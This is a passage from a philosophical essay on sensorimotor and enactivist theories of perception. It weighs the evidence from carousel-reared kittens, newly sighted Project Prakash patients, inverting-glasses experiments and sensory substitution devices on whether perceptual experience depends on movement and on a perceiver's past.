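Di Paolo and colleagues argue that accommodation always involves some randomness, in the agent's search or in how its surroundings respond. If the girl already had a sure way of dealing with slopes, the slope would not really have disturbed her scheme, even if she seemed to struggle at first. This follows largely from how they define a disturbance. It doesn't mean that learners search blindly, because they can learn from how they fail and they begin with something that already works. In support, Di Paolo and colleagues cite an experiment by Kostrubiec and colleagues in which people learned a new pattern of coordination. Those who could already do something similar adjusted it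 slightly, while the others switched abruptly to a new pattern. This is evidence that people's existing skills shape how they learn to move, but it is less direct evidence about perception, because the experiment doesn't show that anything came to look or feel different.

The account is a framework rather than a working model. Its authors illustrate it with babies and bouncing balls instead of a simulated agent, and they leave open which changes in the nervous system repair a scheme. They also recognise that analysing one scheme does not fully describe a perceiver, because it leaves out the agent's other skills. Two agents could have exactly the same feeding scheme, though one can do nothing else and the other has many other skills. According to the sensorimotor approach, the second agent's perception may be much richer even while both are feeding.

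Di Paolo and colleagues note that "mastery" can mean either having a skill or the process of acquiring one, and they think that equilibration involves both. But a robot could have a skill without having learned it. It could leave the factory with settings copied from a robot that has practised bouncing balls for months. Stability and transition concern what happens when a robot bounces a ball, so the new robot meets both requirements as soon as it is given a ball. It has an equilibrated scheme without having been through equilibration. Di Paolo and colleagues do describe an obstacle as the failure of something that used to work, and nothing has worked for the new robot before. But a heavy ball would disrupt its bouncing just as it would disrupt the practised robot's.

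They also argue that learners can acquire most skills only by building on earlier ones. This explains why no human being acquires a rich set of perceptual skills without a long history, but it concerns how people acquire the skills.

### Is the past more than a cause?

The same reasoning can be used against the historical reading in general. Suppose past interactions affect a person's experience only through the changes they have left in her, the only route Myin and Degenaar describe. Those changes could in principle have come about in some other way, and someone who had them would still explore the world and respond to it just as she does. Her past therefore seems to be only a cause of her experience.

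Some statements of enactivism are compatible with this conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thesis that Hutto later defended with Myin, in a version of enactivism that denies content to basic minds. According to this thesis, an organism's past interactions and its present environment ground, shape and explain the interactions that constitute its mind. The past is the source of the organism's current tendencies and skills, and a cause could play that role, although "ground" could mean something stronger than "cause".

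Enactivists can reply that perceiving is a process that takes time. Hutto argues that if experience is a kind of exploration, it can't be identical to what reaches the senses at an instant. A person who squeezes a sponge feels its softness throughout the squeeze, so the beginning of the squeeze is part of the experience rather than a cause of it. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that experience depends only on the perceiver's condition at an instant. But it includes only a few seconds of the perceiver's past, and someone who had never touched a sponge could squeeze one for just as long.

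An enactivist could try to include more of a perceiver's past by treating a whole life as one process. Buhrmann and colleagues defined the sensorimotor habitat as the set of paths open to an agent. Pak comes close to the whole-life view by redefining it as the agent's lifelong trajectory through its sensorimotor environment. On Pak's definition, two perceivers with different pasts have different habitats even if they are now exactly alike. But it doesn't follow that a sponge feels different to them. Similarly, a runner's last kilometre is part of a marathon only if she has run the rest, but how hard it feels depends on her state when she reaches it.

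A different reply is that a skill's identity depends on the practice it belongs to. Moving a piece of wood diagonally across a board is a bishop's move only as part of chess. Myin and Degenaar suggest something similar about language, whose structure they describe as implicit in people's practices and "spread out in time". They don't argue that the identity of perceptual skills depends on a practice, but an enactivist could. On this view, a sensitivity to certain shapes would be a skill for seeing bottles only because it is part of a life of reaching for bottles, pouring from them and putting them down.

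But the practice needn't lie in the perceiver's own past. A newcomer can take up chess, which other people have played for centuries. If the relevant practice is instead the perceiver's own skills, as the example of the two feeding agents suggests, then she has those skills now, and so would an exact duplicate. The reply is also more convincing for chess and reading, which have shared rules, than for seeing that the ground slopes, which a solitary animal can do. Even where the reply works, it identifies which skill someone is using, which may not determine how using it feels.

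The case for treating the past as more than a cause of perceptual skill is stronger when we ask what separates success from failure. O'Regan and Noë credit even a broken missile guidance system with an "ineffectual mastery" of its contingencies. Hutto asks why we shouldn't say that it has perfect mastery of a different set, the ones its faulty steering produces. We can't tell which of two missiles is broken by comparing what they do unless we know what missiles are for, which their designers decide. For eyes and other natural systems, Hutto appeals to biological functions, which depend on what systems of the same type did to good effect in the past. If he is right, two systems could be in exactly the same condition, yet one could be working properly and the other failing because their functions differ.

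In this case, the past would settle something that the perceiver's present condition leaves open. But it would mainly be her ancestors' past, since Hutto doesn't think people learn to see. There may also be a standard in the present, since Di Paolo and colleagues suggest that an agent can evaluate what it does by whether its cycle of action closes again, and ultimately by whether it stays alive. Hutto's argument also doesn't show that the past affects what experience is like. He allows that a creature that fails to perceive what it should can still have experiences, and he thinks their character depends on how its senses respond to what it encounters.

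## What happens to perception when early interaction is missing or restricted?

A 1963 experiment on kittens by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein seems to show that animals do not come to see if they have little chance to practise. If basic seeing were like breathing, as Hutto thinks, they should come to see anyway. Varela, Thompson and Rosch cited the experiment as evidence that animals see objects by visually guiding their actions, rather than by extracting features from an image.

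### The carried kittens

Held and Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and then put each pair in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk around, while the other rode in a small gondola that copied the first kitten's movements. Both therefore received much the same visual stimulation, but only the walking kitten's stimulation depended on its own steps.

Held and Hein then tested whether each kitten stretched out its paws when lowered towards a surface, and whether it blinked at an approaching object. They also put it on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The walkers passed all three tests. The carried kittens did not, and on the cliff they showed no sign of telling the deep side from the shallow one. They recovered within days once they could run about in the light, so the carousel had only delayed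 these abilities.

In 1970, Hein and his colleagues tested whether the carried kittens were simply timid or clumsy by letting kittens use one eye while they walked and the other while they rode. Each kitten stretched out its paws and avoided the deep side when using the first eye, but failed both tests when using the other. In another of their experiments, kittens that had ridden before they walked needed significantly more hours to learn to stretch out their paws than kittens that had always walked. Besides depriving them of practice, riding may therefore have taught them that what they saw had nothing to do with what they did.

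Other researchers had trouble replicating the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk and his colleagues suggested that carried kittens fail because they pay little attention to their surroundings. They gave some kittens toy cars to watch, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups could tell the deep side from the shallow one, although they had not walked in the light. Kittens that had a similar amount of light but nothing to hold their attention could not. Inattention could also explain the experiment with separate eyes, since a kitten may have looked less carefully through the eye it used while riding.

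Even if self-movement does make the difference, it is unclear what the carried kittens lacked. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, a critic of enactivism, suggests that they did not have enough experience of walking on edges. Barandiaran, in *Pushing the accelerator on enactive perception*, replies that the kittens that walked had no experience of edges either. But he concedes that some of these experiments may not distinguish a failure to perceive from a failure to coordinate perception with action. A kitten might see a deep drop and still step onto the glass because it hasn't learned to guide its steps by what it sees.

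Research on human infants supports this second interpretation. The psychologist Karen Adolph found that babies who have learned to avoid risky drops while crawling don't automatically avoid them when they begin to walk. Drops probably still look deep to a baby when she stands up, but she has to learn again which ones she can manage. If so, behaviour on a cliff doesn't reliably show how the cliff looks.

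### Molyneux's question

People who gain sight late can at least report what they see. In the seventeenth century, the Dublin lawyer William Molyneux wrote to the philosopher John Locke about a person born blind who can tell a cube from a sphere by touch. He asked whether this person, if given sight, could tell which was which "by the use of his vision alone". (*Obstacles to Testing Molyneux’s Question Empirically* reproduces the letter's wording.) Berkeley's theory implies that the person could not, because he would not yet have learned what his visual sensations suggest about touch.

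The sensorimotor theory could support either answer to Molyneux's question. O'Regan and Noë identify a shape's visual quality with distortions that would be new to Molyneux's subject, so he might have to learn them. But someone walking around a cube sees its corners in much the same order as he would feel them by moving a hand around it, so the subject might be able to use some of what he already knows from touch.

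Project Prakash, which treats blind children in India and studies how their sight develops, made it possible to test the question. In 2011 Held, Pawan Sinha and their colleagues reported on five patients aged 8 to 17. Four had been born with dense cataracts and one with clouded corneas, and before surgery they could tell little more than light from dark. Within two days of surgery on the first eye, the researchers had each patient look at or feel one shape from a children's set, then pick it out from a pair. They used 20 pairs, and a patient who guessed would have been right about half the time.

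| Sample and choice | Average correct |
|---|---|
| Felt, then felt | 98% |
| Seen, then seen | 92% |
| Felt, then seen | 58% |

The patients could therefore tell the shapes apart by touch and by sight, but they did little better than chance when they had to match a felt shape to a seen one. The researchers later retested three of them with new shapes and no training in between, and all three did significantly better than chance. Two were retested after five and seven days, but the third was retested after almost five months, so the evidence that people learn to match shapes across the two senses within days comes from only two children.

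Held and his colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question is probably no. Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, objects that the patients may not have seen the shapes well enough for a fair test. They could have matched one seen object to another by simple features, such as the number of lines, without seeing their three-dimensional shapes. If so, they failed to match touch to sight because they couldn't see the shapes properly, and they may have improved because they came to see better.

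Waiting until patients see well doesn't easily overcome this objection, because someone who has spent weeks looking at things has usually handled them too, and so has had time to learn how their look relates to their feel. Held and his colleagues thought that patients improved too quickly to have learned to see in three dimensions, which seems to take months. They suggested that patients instead learn to match features that both sight and touch can detect, such as corners and curves. This explains the speed, but it makes the result less relevant to Molyneux, who asked about whole shapes, a cube and a sphere, rather than their features.

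A smaller study in Ethiopia found better matching. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (Maimon, Netzer and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of two boys, aged 11 and 13, who were born with cataracts in both eyes. Four or five days after surgery, each boy felt a wooden shape inside a black bag and pointed to the matching shape in nine of ten trials. A child who guessed would do that well about once in a hundred attempts. But the researchers could not test the boys before or immediately after surgery, so the boys might have learned to match in those few days, as Held's patients seem to have done. The boys also had some sight before surgery, enough to see a hand moving.

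Learning to combine sight and touch takes longer than learning to match them. Senna, Andres and colleagues (2021), in *Development of multisensory integration following prolonged early-onset visual deprivation*, found that patients began to integrate the two senses soon after surgery, and that some did so optimally within years. The patients' progress depended on experience and on how sharp their sight was after surgery.

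### What late sight does not restore

Some effects of early blindness last much longer. The two boys in Ethiopia could see with each eye separately but could not combine the two images to see depth. *The Role of Early Visual Experience in Cross‐Signal Dependency Detection* (Gupta, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people who gain sight late also have lasting difficulty with fine detail and with recognising shapes and faces. They generally do better with motion, which they can use to pick out separate objects in a moving scene.

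Gupta and colleagues tested how well people notice that two signals tend to occur together. Participants watched two flashing discs for 20 seconds and judged which one flashed more in time with a ring or a series of beeps. Fifteen people who had had surgery at least three years earlier were right 77.7% of the time, compared with 86.6% for 21 people with normal sight. A separate group of 12 children showed no clear improvement during the first month after surgery and did worse than the patients who had had surgery years before, which suggests that the ability develops slowly. But the patients with years of sight were also about eight years older on average, so age could explain some of the difference.

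People may also have an ability but not use it automatically. When sighted people cross their hands, they become worse at telling which hand was touched first, because they automatically relate each touch to its place in visual space, where the right hand is now on the left. Badde, Sourav and colleagues (2026), in *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability*, tested 19 people who were born with cataracts and later had them removed, though not all took part in both experiments. In the first experiment, which used only touches, crossing their hands did not make them worse. The second mixed in sounds from loudspeakers, so that on most trials participants had to locate something in the space around them. In this experiment, crossing their hands impaired their touch judgements about as much as it did those of sighted people. People whose cataracts had developed later in childhood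 showed the effect in both experiments.

Badde and colleagues conclude that people need early sight to relate touch to visual space automatically, but can still relate the two without it. This matters for theories that explain perception by mastery, since two people may have the same skill yet perceive differently because only one of them uses it without prompting. O'Regan and Noë can accept this, because they hold that experience depends on the mastery a person is currently exercising.

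Evidence is mixed on the size-weight illusion, in which most people judge the smaller of two equally heavy objects to be heavier. Piller, Senna and Ernst (2023), in *Visual experience shapes the Bouba-Kiki effect and the size-weight illusion*, found that the illusion was absent shortly after patients gained sight and appeared within months. Pant, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021), in *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired*, found a normal illusion in people with a history of early blindness. The two findings are compatible if the people in the second study had already had time to develop the illusion.

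The order in which people receive visual input may also matter. Newborns see little colour because the relevant cells in their eyes take about four months to mature. Children who gain sight later receive full colour from the start. The Hindu's *Brains that don’t see in greyscale first over-rely on colours* describes a study which found that these children come to depend on colour too much. According to IndiaBioscience, the study compared ten treated children with ten who had normal sight.

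All of these patients had interacted with the world before surgery. They had walked, reached and handled things for years without useful sight, but this had not made up for the missing visual input. They continued to move and handle things after surgery, so the studies do not show that looking alone was enough once they could see. Held and his colleagues explicitly left open whether patients must see and touch the same objects together to learn the match, or whether separate experience of each sense would be enough.

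### Abilities present from the start

Researchers can look for abilities that infants show before they have had much time to learn. One much-studied case, like Noë's tomato, involves an object that is partly out of sight. Infants watch a rod moving behind a box that hides its middle. Once they lose interest, the researchers remove the box and show them either a complete rod or two separate pieces. Infants tend to look longer at what is new to them. At about four months they look longer at the two pieces, which suggests that they had seen a single rod behind the box. Newborns look longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two pieces.

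People are apparently not born seeing partly hidden objects as whole. Dima Amso and Scott Johnson proposed that infants start to do so partly because they get better at directing their eyes, which would fit the sensorimotor theory well. But Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) argue that evidence about how infants use motion to see a rod as one object is consistent with unlearned mechanisms. They point out that even if one perceptual ability depends on another, it doesn't follow that infants learn the connection. An ability missing at birth may mature later, as teeth do.

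Newborns might also be able to match touch to sight. In 1979 Andrew Meltzoff and Richard Borton reported that infants about a month old could recognise by sight an object they had only felt in their mouths. This would suggest that people are born with a connection between the two senses, but other researchers have found the result hard to replicate.

Experimenters can control what chicks see much more strictly, because chicks can hatch in the dark and still see normally afterwards. Elisabetta Versace and her colleagues (2024) kept newly hatched chicks in darkness for a day with objects that were either smooth or bumpy. When the chicks then saw both kinds for the first time, those that had felt smooth objects approached the smooth one more than those that had felt bumpy objects did. They had had no opportunity to learn how the feel of an object corresponds to its look. The experiment tested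 texture, whereas Molyneux's question is about shape, and chicks are much more mature at hatching than human babies are at birth. Still, the result shows that at least one species can recognise by sight something it has only touched.

Giorgio Vallortigara and his colleagues (2005) found a preference that requires even less experience. They showed a few moving points of light to chicks that had never seen anything. The chicks preferred points that moved like the joints of a walking animal to points that moved in other ways. People may have a similar ability. According to MIT News, many researchers believed that babies learn to recognise human walking by seeing it repeatedly, yet Prakash patients could identify it immediately after gaining sight. But these patients had walked themselves, so they may have recognised a rhythm they already knew from their own movements.

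Learning by walking is a less obvious explanation for another result from Project Prakash. Maimon and colleagues note that Prakash patients were susceptible to certain illusions immediately after surgery. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal lines lie across a drawing of receding railway tracks, and the upper line looks longer. One might expect this illusion to depend on having learned about distance and perspective (Wall Street Journal, 2017). If it was among those the patients experienced, they responded to a cue for distance before they could have learned by walking what it meant.

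Given these findings, some perceptual organisation is evidently specified in advance. This conflicts with *Perception as self-organizing interaction* (Leisman, Roy and Alfasi, 2026), which claims that perceptual organisation is not specified in advance but develops as agents learn how their actions change what they sense. Berkeley's older form of the action-based view can accept the findings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his defenders could say that in some animals the connection between sight and touch is innate. Vision would then still depend on touch for its significance, but the animal would not have to learn the connection by acting.

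### Children who cannot walk

Prinz's most direct evidence against a role for movement comes from children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles and can prevent a child from ever walking. He argues that these children understand space visually as well as other children do, although they could hardly move when they were young. If he is right, self-produced locomotion is not necessary for seeing how things are laid out.

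Barandiaran replies that these children can still move their heads and eyes normally. He says enactivists claim only that a developing organism must be able to learn how changes of perspective and its own movements affect what it senses, not that every kind of movement is necessary. A child learns this when she turns her head to follow her mother across the room.

There is independent evidence that eye movements matter. Barandiaran cites experiments by Pierre Buisseret and his colleagues, who disabled some of the eye muscles in kittens. Cells in the kittens' visual cortex then failed to respond to features at right angles to the movements those muscles would have made. This is better evidence about vision than a kitten's behaviour on a visual cliff, because it concerns how the visual system responds rather than how the animal acts, but it doesn't show what the kittens experienced. Hein later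 proposed that eye movements provide an innate link on which the development of all visually coordinated movement depends.

But the reply creates a problem for enactivists who also rely on the carousel, because the carried kittens could move their eyes too. If eye movements are enough for children with spinal muscular atrophy, it is unclear why they were not enough for the kittens. An enactivist could say that different skills require different movements, so turning the head teaches a child where things are, but a kitten learns to avoid a drop only by walking. This is plausible, and it implies that children who have never walked should differ from others in some perceptual skills connected with walking. Prinz's claim is about their general understanding of space, so it does not settle whether they do.

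### What self-movement is needed for

The evidence that an animal must move itself is strongest for visually guided action. Kittens raised without seeing their own paws would stretch them towards a surface but could not aim them accurately. When Hein and his colleagues let kittens see their paws with only one eye, the kittens could aim accurately with that eye but not with the other. It seems they had to learn how their movements looked. People who gain sight late have a related difficulty. *Impact of Congenital Visual Impairment on Early‐Life Exploration* describes a study in which patients' timing when reaching for objects improved after about a year of sight, while their grip still differed from that of sighted people.

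It is much less clear that anyone must walk or reach for the world to look three-dimensional. The kittens that watched toy cars learned to distinguish the two sides of the cliff without walking in the light. Seeing depth with two eyes, seeing fine detail and relating touch automatically to visual space all seem to require early visual input, which years of moving about in blindness cannot replace. Whether that input would be enough for an infant who could not move even her eyes is unknown, since sighted infants look around from birth. (Adults who become paralysed are a different case, because they learned to see while they could still move.)

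People probably need a few days of sight before they can match a felt shape to a seen one, although Schwenkler's objection leaves open the possibility that the ability is inborn and poor vision hides it. The chicks need no visual experience or practice in visually guided movement to prefer the movements of a walking animal. If a history of interaction explains this preference, it must be mainly their ancestors' history.

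## What changes when an adult's link between movement and sensation is altered?

Adults wearing distorting glasses are in some ways better subjects for testing the sensorimotor theory than newly hatched chicks or carried kittens. They start with normal sight, they can describe what they experience, and the experimenter knows how the glasses alter the effect of each movement. If the theory is right, the glasses should disrupt their experience at first, and that experience should change again as they master the new relation between movement and sensation.

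### Life with inverting glasses

In the 1890s the American psychologist George Stratton covered his left eye and wore lenses over his right eye that rotated the retinal image 180 degrees, swapping up with down and left with right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wore them for 81.5 hours over eight days in the longer of two such experiments. At first, almost every movement went wrong. His hand went to a different place from the one he intended, and the whole scene seemed to swing when he moved his head.

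Stratton, in *Vision Without Inversion of the Retinal Image*, reports that by the seventh day he felt completely at home in the scene while pacing his room. When he sat still, he often felt the unseen parts of his body in their old places, but rocking his chair brought most of them into line with what he saw. On one occasion, he moved a hot iron with his right hand towards where his old habits placed his left hand. He felt his left hand shrink from the heat, although the iron was several feet away and moving further off. Everything looked right side up as long as he vividly felt his body in its new position. When he thought of the old position, he seemed to be looking at the scene from an upside-down body.

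At Innsbruck, Theodor Erismann and his student Ivo Kohler ran experiments in which people wore such glasses for weeks or months. *The world is upside down* (Sachse, Beermann and colleagues, 2017) describes the typical course. For the first three days everything looked upside down, and wearers might hold a cup the wrong way up when someone was about to fill it. By the fifth day, an object could suddenly turn upright when they traced its outline with their hands. From the sixth day, everything looked upright all the time. Kohler himself wore reversing glasses for 124 days.

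The psychologist James Taylor studied the mathematician Seymour Papert, who wore left-right reversing glasses for only part of each day and so switched between two links between movement and sensation. Papert eventually learned to ride a bicycle with the glasses on or off. Taylor went further than most sensorimotor theorists and held that perceiving is nothing more than being ready for many different actions at once.

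### Why the scene swings

The swinging is the most consistent finding in this research. Myin and Degenaar argue from it that visual experience depends on how stimulation changes with movement, not on the stimulation alone. The glasses only turn the image over, so if the image were all that mattered, the world would look upside down but would not seem to move.

Suppose a woman is wearing glasses that reverse left and right, so a cup on her right appears on her left. Her eyes move behind the glasses, so eye movements keep their usual effects, and she can look straight at the cup by turning her eyes left. But the glasses move with her head, which reverses the usual effects of head movements. She has to turn her head right to face the cup, and if she turns it left, the cup slides further out of view.

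Degenaar (2014), in *Through the inverting glass*, describes this conflict from his own experience. At first, he saw things in different directions when he moved his eyes than when he moved his head. He needed 123 hours of practice to see where things were without conflict. The change was abrupt, like switching from seeing a duck to seeing a rabbit in the same drawing. Even then, his experience remained different from normal vision. Degenaar is a sensorimotor theorist reporting on himself, so his account is weaker evidence than the swinging, which Stratton noticed long before sensorimotor theory existed.

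The swinging has another possible explanation. Since the nineteenth century, physiologists have proposed that the visual system receives a copy of each command to move the eyes and uses it to cancel the image shift that the movement should cause. Any remaining shift looks like movement in the world. A similar process for head movements would make the scene swing when glasses reverse the expected shift, and the swinging would stop once the brain had learned the new relation. On this account, the cancellation causes the world to look stable, but knowledge of contingencies need not be part of the experience itself.

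### Does the world turn upright again?

Stratton's descriptions of his body suggest that he came to feel it where he saw it, while the way things looked stayed the same. After a later experiment, in which mirrors showed him his body from above, he wrote that if we always saw our bodies a hundred yards away, we would probably feel them there too. Supporters of this account, such as the psychologist Charles Harris, can point out that when Stratton took off the lenses, the ordinary scene bewildered him for several hours, but he hardly felt that it was upside down. If his vision had turned over to compensate for the lenses, the scene should have looked inverted.

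According to Sachse and colleagues, the Innsbruck wearers did report such an after-effect, seeing the whole world upside down for a few minutes after taking off the glasses. This is some evidence that their vision had changed, but other researchers have not found the same effect.

In 1999 David Linden and his colleagues published a study of four men who wore inverting glasses for six to ten days. Three of the four belonged to the research team. Within days they could walk without a stick, and later they cycled and found their way around a crowded department store. Yet none of them ever said that the world looked upright. After taking off the glasses, they felt only brief dizziness.

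Linden and his colleagues tested the men's vision as well as asking them what they saw. People tend to assume that light comes from above, so a disc that is lighter at the top looks like a bump. Through inverting glasses it looks like a hollow. If the men had begun to see upright again, the disc should have gone back to looking like a bump, but for three of them it didn't. The fourth began to give ambiguous answers on the fifth day. The glasses turned upside-down print the right way up, and the men continued to read it faster than ordinary print. Brain scans showed no change in how the early visual areas map the visual field. The researchers suggested that earlier wearers had learned to reinterpret an inverted view and had described this as seeing upright.

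Hurley and Noë (2003) argued that vision does right itself in the final stage of adaptation. They objected that if only the felt position of the body changed, people who adapt to left-right reversal would be wrong about their own experience. Things on the right would still look and feel to them as if they were on the left, but they would come to think that those things looked and felt as if they were on the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that nobody has to make this mistake. A wearer could get used to how things look when reversed, as people can learn to read mirror writing fluently, and stop noticing anything odd. This seems right, and it means that a wearer who says things look normal may only mean that nothing clashes any more.

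Degenaar thinks that asking whether the "visual image" turns over misleads researchers. If seeing is a collection of skills rather than having an inner picture, some skills may adapt before others. O'Regan and Noë mention wearers who learned to see which side a car was passing on while its licence plate still looked like mirror writing. A single picture that was either inverted or upright couldn't easily explain this, although a brain that handles location and letters separately could.

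### Does the wearer have to move?

Wearers who keep their heads still adapt much less. Myin and Degenaar report that when a chin rest holds the head still, only the felt position of the body seems to change. They conclude that vision adapts only if the wearer actively looks around, as opposed to reaching for things.

Much of the evidence about movement comes from prisms that shift the view sideways. Helmholtz practised reaching for targets while looking through prisms that shifted everything 16 to 18 degrees to the left. He missed at first and then improved, and when he took the prisms off he reached too far to the right. In a later experiment, Held asked people wearing prisms to move one hand back and forth in time with a metronome, or had an experimenter move it for them. They saw the same thing in both cases but adapted only when they moved the hand themselves.

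Other researchers found adaptation in people whose limbs someone else moved, and even in people who did not move at all, provided the conflict between the limb's seen and felt positions was obvious enough. Moving one's own arm may help mainly because people feel a moving arm's position more accurately, which makes the conflict more noticeable. These results count against Hurley and Noë, who maintained that people adapt only by relearning how their movements affect what they see. The results are less of a problem for Myin and Degenaar, who can say that such experiments change where people feel their limbs are without changing their vision.

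### Seeing with the skin or the ears

Sensory substitution devices deliver the information of one sense through another, rather than distorting an existing sense. The neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita built a device that turned the picture from a low-resolution video camera into a pattern of vibrations on a blind person's back. Later versions stimulated the tongue electrically. New users felt only the stimulation on their skin, but many soon stopped noticing it and described objects in front of them. They reported, for example, that approaching objects grew larger. With a lot of training, they could tell shapes, sizes and locations apart, and even bat a ball.

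Users learned this only if they controlled the camera themselves. Those who received the signals passively kept feeling a meaningless tickling. Hurley and Noë explain this with the sensorimotor theory. On their account, passive users can't find out how the signals change with movement, so they can't learn to use them as people use vision. But passive users also don't know where the camera is pointing. If the pattern on a user's back slides to the left, she can't tell whether an object has moved or the camera has turned. She may therefore be unable to work out anything about the scene, whichever theory of visual experience is correct. An experimenter could test this by moving the camera while giving her another reliable sign of how it moves. If she then perceived objects in front of her, controlling the camera would be useful but not necessary.

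The psychologist Malika Auvray and her colleagues trained blindfolded people to use The vOICe, a device that scans a camera image from left to right and turns it into sound. Higher points in the image have a higher pitch, and brighter points are louder. Here too, learners had to control the camera. With practice they could locate objects and recognise what kind of thing they were. They tended to say that recognising objects was like hearing, while locating them was more like seeing. Both tasks relied on sound, so this difference suggests that the experience of using a device depends partly on what people do with it. But they may have compared locating objects to seeing only because people usually locate silent objects by sight.

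Some researchers have tried to add a sense that people lack. In 2005 Saskia Nagel, Peter König and their colleagues reported on four people who had worn a belt of small vibrating motors for six weeks. The motor closest to north was always on, so the vibration moved around the waist as the wearer turned. Two wearers said that their experience of space had changed, and the other two noticed little. In the group's larger 2023 study, people who had trained with such a belt for six weeks learned the layout of a virtual town more accurately than people without one. This shows that wearers can use the signal, but not that they experience space differently, since a walker with a good compass might do equally well.

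### Colours tied to eye movements

Sensorimotor theorists would have stronger evidence if a new link between movement and sensation could change a quality as basic as colour. Kohler tested glasses whose two halves were different colours, so the tint changed with the direction of the wearer's gaze. After people took the glasses off, the colours they saw still depended on where they looked.

Bompas and O'Regan (2006), in *More evidence for sensorimotor adaptation in color perception*, produced a similar effect using a computer screen. They trained participants with patches that were red after an eye movement in one direction and green after a movement in the other. Before and after this training, participants compared the colours of two spots, one seen with a leftward eye movement and the other with a rightward one. After training, the direction of eye movement affected how red or green a spot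 looked. Bompas and O'Regan think that Kohler, who attributed his results to eye position rather than eye movement, may have discovered this effect without realising it.

Position is generally hard to rule out, since other researchers have produced opposite colour after-effects at the same place on the retina by having people look in different directions. Even if movement is the cause, the effect is a shift in a colour that people could already see. It would show that a learned link with movement can influence colour experience, but not that colour experience consists of such links.

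In a related experiment on time, Bansal, Weech and Barnett-Cowan (2019), in *Movement-Contingent Time Flow in Virtual Reality Causes Temporal Recalibration*, had people play a virtual reality game in which events slowed to an eighth of their normal speed whenever the player stood still. Afterwards, the players watched a dot circle on a screen and tried to reproduce how long it had moved. When they did this by moving a mouse in a circle, their intervals were about 15% too short. People who had played the ordinary version showed no such change. Bansal and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they expected that, after the game, time would seem to pass differently when people moved. But the change didn't appear when players marked the interval with two button presses, so the game may have altered how they timed their movements rather than how long anything seemed to last.

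### When brain areas receive new signals

If the sensorimotor theory is right, the part of the brain that a signal reaches should not by itself determine what the experience is like. Hurley and Noë distinguished two possible results when a brain area begins to receive signals from a new source. In *cortical dominance*, the area keeps producing the same kind of experience as before. For example, some people who have lost an arm feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing hand, apparently because signals from the face now reach the area that used to serve the hand. In *cortical deference*, the kind of experience matches the new source instead. For example, when people who have been blind from an early age read Braille, their visual cortex is active, but they feel the dots by touch.

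One of Hurley and Noë's examples of deference comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the pathway to the auditory cortex on one side of the brain. They then trained the animals to go to one spout for a reward when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light, using lights that only the normal side of the brain could register. When a light later appeared where only the rewired side could register it, the ferrets generally went to the spout for lights. They therefore seem to have treated activity in their auditory cortex as a sign of light rather than sound.

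Hurley and Noë propose that an area defers when its new signals become part of a working loop of movement and feedback. The ferrets could turn their eyes and heads and find out how the signals changed. A person with a missing arm can't explore anything with it, so the signals that reach the old hand area never acquire a new role. This explains the contrast well but has difficulty with synaesthesia, in which, for example, a person sees colours when she hears words. Synaesthetes explore the world normally all their lives, yet the extra colours don't usually go away. A theorist who ties experience to brain structure could also predict the ferrets' behaviour, because their rewired auditory cortex developed an organisation partly like that of visual cortex.

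### How much change should there be?

Prinz and the philosopher Ned Block deny that tactile cameras support the sensorimotor theory. They argue that a trained user still has tactile experiences but has learned to tell from them what is in front of her, much as a blind person does with a cane.

Myin and Degenaar reply that the theory predicts partial change. A device adds new regularities to those of touch without removing the old ones. The vibrations still stop if someone lifts the device off the user's skin, and she can still feel an itch underneath it. So the experience should be partly like touch and partly like vision. They make the same argument about inverting glasses, which change the effects of head movements but not those of eye movements.

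This reply could make the theory untestable. A theorist can say that the user has become attuned to the new regularities if her experience changes, and that her old attunement has persisted if it doesn't. To avoid this, the theorist must state in advance which regularities a device reproduces. Bach-y-Rita's camera reproduces the way an object's image grows as one approaches it, but not the way the light from coloured surfaces changes with the illumination. The theory then predicts that users will experience things as approaching but will not experience colours. The first prediction fits users' reports. The second is a weak test, because on any theory a black-and-white camera gives users no information about colour.

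A riskier prediction requires measuring attunement by something other than people's reports of their experience, such as their performance. By that measure, Linden's results seem to count against the theory, since the men could cycle although the world still looked inverted. Myin and Degenaar could answer that the men had mastered steering but not reading, and were still slow at ordinary print when the experiment ended. If so, someone who wears the glasses until she reads ordinary print as quickly as she used to should also find that the letters look the right way up. If they still looked inverted to her, as the comparison with mirror writing suggests they might, it would be hard to maintain that what a person has mastered determines how things look.

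### The past and the state it leaves

Even if such an experiment succeeded, it would not show which of the historical and present-state views is correct. Stratton's eight days with his lenses added to his history and also changed his brain and habits, so both views are consistent with everything in his diary. The same is true of people who have learned to use a tactile camera or a belt, and of the ferrets.

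The end of Stratton's experiment counts against a crude version of the historical view, on which a suitable past is enough for stable vision. Stratton had about thirty years of ordinary seeing behind him, yet when he took off the lenses, the room again seemed to swing around him whenever he turned his head, and it still swung slightly the next morning. But defenders of the historical view need only claim that such a past is necessary, and that it must have left the perceiver suitably attuned.

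Better control groups would not show whether perceptual experience depends on a person's past itself or only on her present state, because people who perceive differently after different training are also in different states. An experimenter would have to change a person's past while keeping her state the same, perhaps by putting someone who had never worn the lenses into exactly the state Stratton was in on the eighth day. In the same surroundings, she would say and do just what he did, because what people say and do depends on their present state and surroundings. Experimenters have only what people say and do as evidence, so the result would be the same whichever view was true.

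## Can there be experience without movement?

Stratton had to move around before the inverted scene stopped swinging, but he could have dreamed of that scene while lying still. People can also picture a red car while sitting still, and some surgical patients remember being awake during their operation but unable to move. If experience consists partly in interacting with the world, it is unclear what interaction could be part of these experiences.

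Sensorimotor theorists don't claim that perception requires constant movement. A review of the essay collection *Perception, Action, and Consciousness* lists O'Regan and Noë among those who explicitly deny that it does. Sensorimotor theorists therefore need something other than present movement to connect a motionless perceiver's experiences with action. Their critics doubt that they can find it without conceding that the brain is enough for experience.

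### Causes and constituents

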